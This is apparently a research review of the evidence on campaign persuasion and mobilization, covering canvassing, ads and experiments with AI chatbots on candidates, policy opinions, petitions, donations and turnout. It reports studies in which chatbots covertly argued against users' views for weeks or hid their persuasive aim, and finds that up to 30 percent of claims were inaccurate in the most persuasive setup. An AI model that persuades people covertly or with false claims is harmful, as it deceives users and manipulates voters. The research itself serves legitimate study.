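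These early gains tend to disappear. In Ohio's 2016 US Senate race, Working America's canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but the gain was gone by election day. When the organization canvassed again in the last weeks of the race, it had no measurable effect even at first. The effects of mailers in state senate races also faded, and those of television ads for Texas governor Rick Perry faded within a week.

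The effect of a persuasive phone call may last longer. In January and February 2012, volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign tried to call about 345,000 voters in 19 states and spoke with 16 percent of them. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson 2025) reports that the calls raised Obama's share of the two-candidate vote by 5 points among the people reached, according to surveys a few days later. About 80 percent of the effect remained after six to ten weeks, but a survey at 12 weeks found none. Only about 9 percent of the people called for the first survey answered it. These respondents were 60 years old on average and 91 percent white, so other voters may have reacted differently.

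The second circumstance arises when a candidate has unusually unpopular positions and a campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. Before Oregon's 2008 US Senate election, an abortion rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its views. Many didn't know that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. The group mailed them information about his position, which moved vote choice by 3.9 points. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few incumbents disagree so much with so many of their own potential voters.

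In 2016, Working America looked for persuadable voters differently, by running experiments early in the campaign and using the results to estimate which kinds of voters its canvassers were persuading. It then concentrated on those voters and stopped visiting people who seemed to react badly. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a policy brief by Kalla and Broockman, reports that this approach gained an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In a US Senate race in another state, the gain was 9.3 votes.

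If 5.6 is right, well-targeted persuasion can be worth more than twice as much per conversation as canvassing for turnout. But the evidence for that figure is weaker than a randomized trial would provide. Kalla and Broockman evaluated the retargeted program by comparing changes in opinion among voters who had and hadn't been canvassed, which works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without canvassing. Their estimate for Ohio's presidential race was 2.75 points (interval 0.3 to 5.2), which is consistent with 5.6 if the brief's figure includes two votes for each switch. The 9.3 figure is harder to reconcile with their article, where the estimates for retargeted canvassing in two Senate races were −0.8 and 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman caution that even the few positive results may be flukes.

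### Elections without party labels

Kalla and Broockman argue that late persuasion fails in general elections because voters already have a party label to guide them and have heard most of the information they care to retain. Contact has larger effects in primaries and ballot measure elections, where voters lack that label. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, Working America's canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. The average effect across primaries is uncertain, though, because its interval includes zero. The evidence from ballot measures is stronger.

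The most direct comparison comes from a single canvass in North Carolina in 2016. Canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and US Senate races, then left a flyer about two other contests. The conversations had no measurable effect on either race they covered. But support for the endorsed candidate in the nonpartisan state supreme court race rose by roughly 9 points, even though the canvassers had barely mentioned that race. Some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey, which would exaggerate the flyer's effect.

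The Wisconsin supreme court election described earlier is also officially nonpartisan, so an AI assistant might persuade more people there than in a US Senate race. But many voters in such a prominent contest know which candidate each party supports, so the missing party label may matter less than it did in North Carolina.

### What an average of zero can hide

An average effect near zero could hide large movements in opposite directions. The North Carolina flyer also attacked the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. It seemed to move Black voters toward his opponent and white voters away. Working America hadn't expected this, and removed many white voters from its lists after seeing the results.

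If such reactions were common and predictable, campaigns could avoid the people who react badly. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, looked for large differences of this kind during the 2016 presidential campaign. They ran 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people over 29 weeks, testing 49 ads against a placebo ad for car insurance. The average effect on vote choice was a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack ads and positive ones, and inside and outside battleground states. Smaller or less obvious groups could still react in opposite ways, but a campaign would have trouble finding them without its own experiments.

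Another objection is that these experiments, like turnout trials, measure one additional contact among many. Kalla and Broockman reply that contact also failed to persuade voters in quiet, uncompetitive races. In the competitive states they studied, only about a quarter of the people surveyed recalled any in-person campaign contact, so most people who were canvassed can't have had dozens of other such conversations. They acknowledge, however, that their evidence doesn't show what a whole campaign achieves. Effects too small for one experiment to detect could add up across a campaign.

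Small effects can also decide very close elections. Suppose a campaign reaches all 300,000 people who will vote in a House district and switches 0.13 percent of them from the opponent to its own candidate. Those 390 people would shift the margin by 780 votes, or about a quarter of a percentage point. But the campaign could not know that the effect was real, because the interval around 0.13 extends well below zero.

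Better messages might persuade voters where past ones have failed. In an article for Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman point out that conventional turnout tactics raise turnout by only about 0.2 points on average, while tactics that draw on psychology, such as social pressure, raise it by about 2 points. Persuasion could improve in a similar way, though their 49 experiments show little sign of this.

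### What advertising experiments add

Survey experiments with ads usually find larger effects than field experiments. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 146 experiments that campaigns ran through Swayable, an ad-testing company, in 2018 and 2020. They had access to every eligible test, so campaigns could not leave out tests that failed. The experiments covered 617 video ads, all for Democrats or against Republicans, and more than 500,000 respondents. On average, one ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

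These effects were measured in surveys, immediately after people watched the ad. The differences between ads may be more useful to campaigns than the averages. An ad one standard deviation better than average was about 50 percent more effective. But an ad's tone, messenger or emotional appeal did not reliably predict how well it would do, and features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020. A campaign therefore has to test its ads to find the good ones. Campaigns can use language models to produce many more versions to test at little cost, but this helps only if the versions that do best in surveys also change the most votes in the election, which is very hard to check.

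Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested two explanations for why persuasion so often fails. Voters may resist information that conflicts with their party loyalty, or they may already know so much about the candidates that one more fact makes little difference. The study used the 2020 presidential election to separate these explanations, because voters knew much less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people, messages about Biden had larger effects than messages about Trump.

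In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Kalla estimated that messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points and messages about Trump by about 1.5. Specific messages worked better than vague ones, and one of the most effective described how Biden had helped contain Ebola as vice president. Positive messages about Biden also moved Republicans, including strong ones, which is hard to explain if party loyalty makes people ignore unwelcome information.

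Kalla said that he would not expect effects of that size in a real election. One reason, according to Nickerson and Rogers (2020) in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, is that such experiments isolate a message from the noise of a real campaign, often when people's party loyalties are not fully engaged. The relative sizes of the effects are more informative. They suggest that outreach can persuade most when it tells voters something specific about a candidate they don't know well, which describes many local races better than a presidential election.

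### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which the canvasser asks about the voter's experiences and shares some in return. It has produced some of the best evidence that a conversation can change minds for months. In Broockman and Kalla's 2016 study in South Florida, conversations of about ten minutes on prejudice against transgender people reduced that prejudice for at least three months and increased support for a law against discrimination. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, conversations that included an exchange of personal stories had small effects that lasted at least four months, while those that used only arguments had no effect.

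These results may not carry over to candidates. A voter can become more sympathetic to immigrants and still prefer the same party because of taxes, abortion or habit. Opposing campaigns also spend heavily to win back persuaded voters before election day, but there is rarely a similar effort to reverse a change in attitudes toward a group. Kalla and Broockman note that opinions on issues seem to work differently from candidate choices, and that most survey experiments study issues.

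Deep canvassing has been tried for a candidate at least once, in 2020, when the progressive network People's Action held conversations by phone about the presidential race. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Once Again and with Empathy Deep Conversation as an Election Tactic* (2020), Broockman and Kalla found an average swing of 3.1 points toward Biden, and 5.0 points among independents. The average swing is large compared with the effect of ordinary contact. But the report appeared seven weeks before the election, so the result doesn't show how many of those voters still supported Biden in November.

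A language model could make such long conversations much cheaper. It could ask about a voter's experiences and respond without judgment, but it has no experiences of its own to share, and in the immigration experiments the persuasive effect came from exchanging stories.

### Strategy and election swings before language models

Campaigns were moving toward mobilization before they had language models. Costas Panagopoulos found in *All about that base* (2016) that US presidential campaigns had increasingly focused on rousing their existing supporters rather than winning over other voters. Kalla and Broockman add that the shift appears in both parties, and suggest that the difficulty of persuasion may help explain it. More mobilization in 2026 than in 2012 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had changed campaign strategy. The evidence would be stronger if campaigns that adopted AI outreach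 moved toward mobilization faster than similar campaigns that did not.

Election results can also depend on voters switching parties, and the field experiments do not show otherwise. *Not by turnout alone* (2021), by Seth Hill, Daniel Hopkins and Gregory Huber, examined the change between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections in six important states. It used precinct results and the turnout records of 37 million registered voters to separate changes in who voted from changes in how repeat voters chose. Both mattered, and the balance varied by state. Vote switching toward the Republicans was especially important in Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which had the largest Republican swings.

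This is consistent with the finding that campaign contact rarely changes votes. Between the two elections, voters had four years of news and a new pair of candidates to react to, which could change far more votes than a mailer or a visit.

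## What AI conversation does to opinions and candidate preference

A single conversation with an AI chatbot typically moves people's opinions on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it moves their preference between two well-known presidential candidates much less. Almost all of the evidence comes from survey experiments, so these are effects per person reached.

### Candidates in three national elections

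*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The chatbot had instructions to stay respectful, rely on facts and address the participant's stated political priorities. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The study also ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around those countries' 2025 elections.

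Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points toward him, according to Brewminate. Across all participants, the two chatbots left people 2.9 points apart, compared with 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps compare chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so each chatbot accounts for about half of the gap if the two are equally persuasive.

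A change on a preference scale may not change any votes. In the published reviews of the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee asked how much it matters if a committed supporter moves from 100 to 98. The paper's supplement helps answer this because participants were also asked how they would vote if the election took place that day. In the US, Harris's share was 3.1 points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one, and Trump's share was 2.2 points lower. The margin therefore differed by 5.3 points between the two groups, which works out to about 2.6 net votes per 100 conversations for each chatbot. In Canada, the corresponding differences were 8.4 and 9.8 points, or about 9 net votes per 100 conversations.

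By this measure, the American chatbots did about as well as canvassing for turnout in a major election, which yields about 2.5 net votes per 100 people reached. But the canvassing figure comes from voting records, while the chatbot figure is based on what people said minutes after the conversation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the change in candidate preference remained a month later. If voting intentions fade at the same rate, the chatbots' 2.6 net votes would fall to about 0.9.

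The same conversations also had some mobilizing effect. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. The equivalent difference among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Most participants had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent, and among the rest the differences were 4.0 and 5.2 points. The chatbots had no overall effect on voting likelihood in Canada, and in Poland the main approach raised it only among supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives another reason to doubt that chatbots are good at rallying supporters. In its experiments on issues such as housing and immigration, AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not detectably increase it.

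In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. For those chatbots, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland.

The largest effects came from an experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize certain psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong opinion, support was 22.7 points higher after a conversation with a chatbot arguing for the measure than after one with a chatbot arguing against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward the measure compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away. Only about 500 people took part, so these estimates are rough. But the pattern matches the field experiments, where contact also has larger effects in ballot measure elections than in general elections.

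It is less clear why Canadians and Poles moved so much more than Americans. Canadian and Polish voters may have known less about their candidates than Americans knew about Trump and Harris, though the experiments did not test this explanation. It would fit Broockman and Kalla's finding that new information persuades people more when they know little to begin with.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

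*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on policy opinions. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 policy positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points.

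Conversation seemed to make the models more persuasive. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Even in the larger study, the written messages moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, so most of the effect did not depend on conversation.

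Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Post-training, when developers shape how an already trained model behaves, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. In one method, they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' baseline effect of 7.3 points, but only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models' effect. It also made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore may not need one of the most powerful models, or permission from the company that makes it.

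The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than the simple ones. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

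Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasized facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In that combination, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

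The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that checked its chatbot's facts might therefore lose little persuasive power, if the chatbot still had enough true claims to make.

### Comparisons with campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models and compared AI persuasion with real campaign ads. In their first experiment in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and others talked with one of four chatbots making the same case. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised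 it by 20.3 on average.

The rest of the comparison is less direct because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of an ad against a higher minimum wage. The researchers instead used an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, which put the ad's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no ads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion the most, by 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the least, by 11.8.

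These experiments also suggest that more facts don't always make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions as the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more sources and numbers weren't associated with larger changes of opinion. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best instructions depend on the model, and that forbidding a chatbot to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make it worse in other ways.

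In this survey, a one-minute video ad moved opinion by 13.5 points, but persuasive mail and ads in the last two months of real general elections have an average effect close to zero. Part of the difference is that the survey asked about a policy, while most of the field experiments asked about candidates. Still, if the survey exaggerates the effects of both the ad and the chatbot, a chatbot that is one and a half times as persuasive as the ad in the survey could have a very small effect in a campaign.

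### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. The first three studies covered ten UK policy issues. Participants chatted by text with a partner, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or a machine. A control group had a non-political chat. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

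The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did compared with the AI. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
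| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50 percent more factual claims. But their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and the AI was still more persuasive. No individual human persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

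The canvassers may have done worse partly because they had to type to strangers, when their experience was in talking to people. The result therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would beat a canvasser at the door.

The second study also included an AI restricted to the debaters' usual length and speed. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. The restricted version had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds. Its effect matched that of the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

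The AI's lead over the best humans seems to come from how much it can say in a given time. The number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best. The researchers can't tell whether each claim adds to the effect, whether more claims make it more likely that one appeals to the reader, or whether people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

### What this means for text messages

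Campaign texts are short, and even fifty words is long for one, so a chatbot that uses them loses much of this advantage. The restricted AI made about one factual claim per 30 words, so two 30-word replies would contain about two claims, compared with 37 in an unrestricted conversation.

Still, the restricted AI moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about 70 percent of what the unrestricted version achieved. It matched a coached champion debater, which is more than good enough for a campaign. For text-length messages, the case for AI rests on the number of conversations it can hold rather than on better arguments.

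The restricted AI also had longer conversations than a texting campaign may get. They averaged 6.4 turns, each consisting of a participant's message and a reply. If a voter asks one question and then stops answering, the campaign has only one short message in which to make its case. But a campaign chatbot doesn't have to wait 92 seconds before replying. The study restricted length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much of the lost persuasion a fast but brief chatbot would recover.

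### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, the assistant secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

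Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive index of three questions detected a small effect. The one open conversation moved the share by 21 points. It moved people by 0.49 points on the underlying five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which agrees well with the results from Britain.

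One reason for the difference is that people rarely received the covert message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and here both went badly. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention.

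The message also had little effect on the people who received it, an estimated one-fifth or so of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention gives the assistant little room to argue. It typically wrote 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even this restrained version made users rate the assistant as more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it.

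Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy, because ordinary users can't be forced into a persuasive conversation. That argument is mainly about companies such as OpenAI or Google secretly slanting their assistants. A campaign's chatbot argues openly for its candidate, so the open conversation is a closer comparison for voters who reply. But a campaign can't force voters to start talking either. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, offering money, and enrolled 4,423, or fewer than one in a thousand.

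### How far the field results still hold

The American experiment on presidential candidates fits the field results fairly well. Half the gap between the two chatbots is a change of 1.1 to 1.5 points in a candidate's vote share. That is within Kalla and Broockman's interval for late personal contact, so their 49 experiments could have failed to detect a real effect of that size. The effects in Canada and Poland, and on policy issues, are much harder to reconcile with the effects of contact in the field.

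Much of the difference probably comes from attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that in most research on AI persuasion, participants have no choice about seeing the message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reply that their participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and stayed for seven on average. They also argue that even if the size of an effect doesn't carry over to the general population, the ranking of models and strategies probably does. They concede that it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey, and call this "a critical bottleneck."

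Participants may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, particularly in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues address this with a follow-up survey of 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect was still detectable, which would be surprising if people had only been polite. But it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month.

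That decline happened without an opposing campaign. In a contested election, the same voter may hear from the other side's chatbot the next day, and the effects of two equally persuasive chatbots would roughly cancel out. None of these experiments had people talk with both sides in turn. A campaign could still gain if it reached more people than its opponent or if its opponent didn't use the technology.

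For a texting campaign, the reply rate matters more than any of this. If a chatbot were as persuasive as those in the Canadian experiment, at 9 net votes per 100 conversations, and 0.9 percent of the people texted replied, as in Wisconsin, it would produce about 0.08 net votes per 100 people targeted. A plain reminder text would produce about 0.2 if it raised turnout by 0.25 points on a list where 90 percent are supporters. The chatbot would need a reply rate of a little over 2 percent to match the reminder. At the American presidential figure of 2.6 net votes per 100 conversations, it would need nearly 8 percent, before allowing for any fading of the effect by election day.

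## Whether AI can move people to act

A short conversation with a chatbot can get people to sign a petition or give away part of a small bonus. The effect on signing seems largest among people who already agree with the cause. It is much less clear whether a chatbot can get people to vote, because the evidence on turnout comes from a chatbot that predates language models and from what people say in surveys.

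### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig welfare. The participant then chatted by text with a leading language model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

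All participants then had the chance to sign the petition. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind it. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (8,000 participants, September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants, March 2026). The second study used some newer models, added two prominent issues and tested strategies designed to get people to act. These new strategies probably don't explain the whole increase, because the effect of one strategy used in both studies also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

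The first study also measured other actions. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organization. The conversation raised donations by about 8p, or 4.9 percent of the bonus. In a tedious task that earned the organization 3p per click, for up to 100 clicks, people who had talked with the persuasive model clicked only 2.3 more times than the control group. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The effects may have been smaller because these actions required money or effort, or because the chatbot was instructed to ask only for a signature.

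The researchers also reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own experiments were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the earlier experiments varied widely, and the control group in the new experiments received no appeal. The results therefore don't show how much a chatbot adds beyond a plain written request to sign.

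### Eight ways to ask

The second study compared eight strategies. Seven came from earlier work on persuasion and behavior, and in the eighth the model could combine those seven freely.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the other seven as it saw fit | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
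| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
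| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

All eight strategies increased signing. Each had about 1,000 participants, so a gap of a point or two between strategies could easily be chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst is too large for that. Still, the worst strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the best. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage with it rather than finding the right technique.

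The choice of strategy mattered much more for attitudes than for signing. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies increased signing without a statistically significant effect on support. Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. In the first study, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions, but the two approaches had nearly the same effect on signing.

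The researchers also checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, the 95 percent interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

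Participants' reports of how much they learned provide stronger evidence. In the first study, the chatbot versions that participants said taught them more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing was −0.15. In the second study, the two correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

These results limit what a campaign can infer from research on opinions. Short text messages leave little room for the facts that often help to change opinions. If facts matter less for getting people to act, keeping messages short may weaken mobilization less than it weakens persuasion. Asking someone when they plan to vote takes only a few words. However, the petition experiments did not limit the length of the chatbot's messages, so this is a guess.

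### People who already agree

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared participants who already supported their petition (those who rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale before the conversation) with everyone else. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among non-supporters, and the effects on action among supporters. Supporters' attitudes barely moved, but the researchers found that starting near the top of the scale did not explain the pattern.

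This is the most direct evidence so far that AI conversation can mobilize as well as persuade. Many people agreed with a petition but would not have signed it without the conversation. For a campaign, the equivalent would be supporters who seldom vote. The same technology also changed the minds of people who disagreed, so the finding doesn't show that mobilization is the better use of a chatbot. It suggests that a campaign should instruct its chatbot to give undecided people more facts and supporters more help with planning.

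The pattern is partly a result of using petitions, though. People who oppose a petition are unlikely to sign it however motivated they are, so an effect on signing will almost always be larger among supporters. But a reminder to vote can also bring out the opponent's supporters, so a campaign still needs to know who its own supporters are.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

The petition experiments compared AI with no appeal. In the fourth study of their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group had a non-political conversation. Each participant could then give any part of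 a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent of the bonus. The difference is 14.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The AI kept its advantage when the goal was action, even though its advantage in changing opinions seemed to come from the amount of information it could supply. But the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Facts may therefore help to produce action if they are about the action itself rather than the issue. This approach is harder to use for voting, because a single vote almost never decides an election, whereas a charity can describe what a small gift pays for.

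The donation effect is much larger than the 4.9 percent in the petition study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different charities, bonuses and models. One likely reason for the larger effect is that the chatbot in the later study asked for a donation, while the chatbot in the earlier study asked for a signature.

The setting again probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage. They had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared answers or write while they waited for a reply. Volunteers in a real texting campaign can paste from a script, which would make them faster. Participants could also donate at most £1, from money they had only just received.

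About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and again let them donate. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. This doesn't matter for a one-time donation, because the charity already has the money, but it could matter a great deal for turnout, because a conversation helps the campaign only if its effect lasts until election day.

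### Why a vote is harder to get than a signature

Participants signed or donated within minutes of the conversation, while a voter who chats with a campaign may have to wait days or weeks to vote. None of these experiments measured how much of the effect remains after a few days. It may fade, since calls from Nickerson's phone bank raised turnout only if they came in the last week before the election. A campaign could reduce this loss by sending another message on election day.

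Voting usually takes more effort too. A voter may have to register, find a polling place, get there and wait in line, while a petition requires a name and an email address. The small effect on the clicking task is a reason to doubt that a conversation leads to as much action when the action takes more effort.

Turnout also has less room to rise than petition signing. Most people would never sign a particular petition unless asked, but much of the electorate votes in a major election without help. If 90 percent of a group would vote anyway, no conversation can raise its turnout by 19.7 points. The remaining nonvoters may also be the least willing to chat with a campaign's software.

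Planning help from an AI might work relatively better for voting than for petitions. Someone who can sign a petition on the next screen has little use for a plan, but a plan can help someone who has to fit a trip to the polls around work. Planning was one of the better strategies for petitions, and planning calls by human callers have raised turnout.

Even on the generous assumption that a conversation raised turnout by as much as it raised signing in the second study, the effect would be smaller than the 25 points needed to match a plain reminder text if 1 percent of recipients replied. But a campaign using AI would send an opening text anyway, so it could gain from both the text and the conversations.

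### Chatbots and voting

The best evidence that a chatbot can raise turnout predates language models. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020) analyzes an experiment with Resistbot, a chatbot that turned people's text messages into faxes to Congress. Before a 2019 election, Resistbot reminded some of its users to vote and gave them information about polling places and hours, which raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot had run similar experiments in 2018 and found smaller but statistically significant increases. It provided the data and paid Mann less than $2,500, but had no right to review the article.

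The 1.8-point effect is about three times the average for cold texts in low-profile elections. But the recipients had already been using Resistbot for politics by choice when it reminded them to vote, and the 2006 trial of warm texts also found a large effect. Mann suggests that a chatbot may be more effective than other impersonal contact because talking with one often feels like talking with a person. The experiment can't separate the effect of that feeling from the effects of the existing relationship or a useful reminder. A campaign that texts strangers lacks that relationship, so its effect would probably be smaller.

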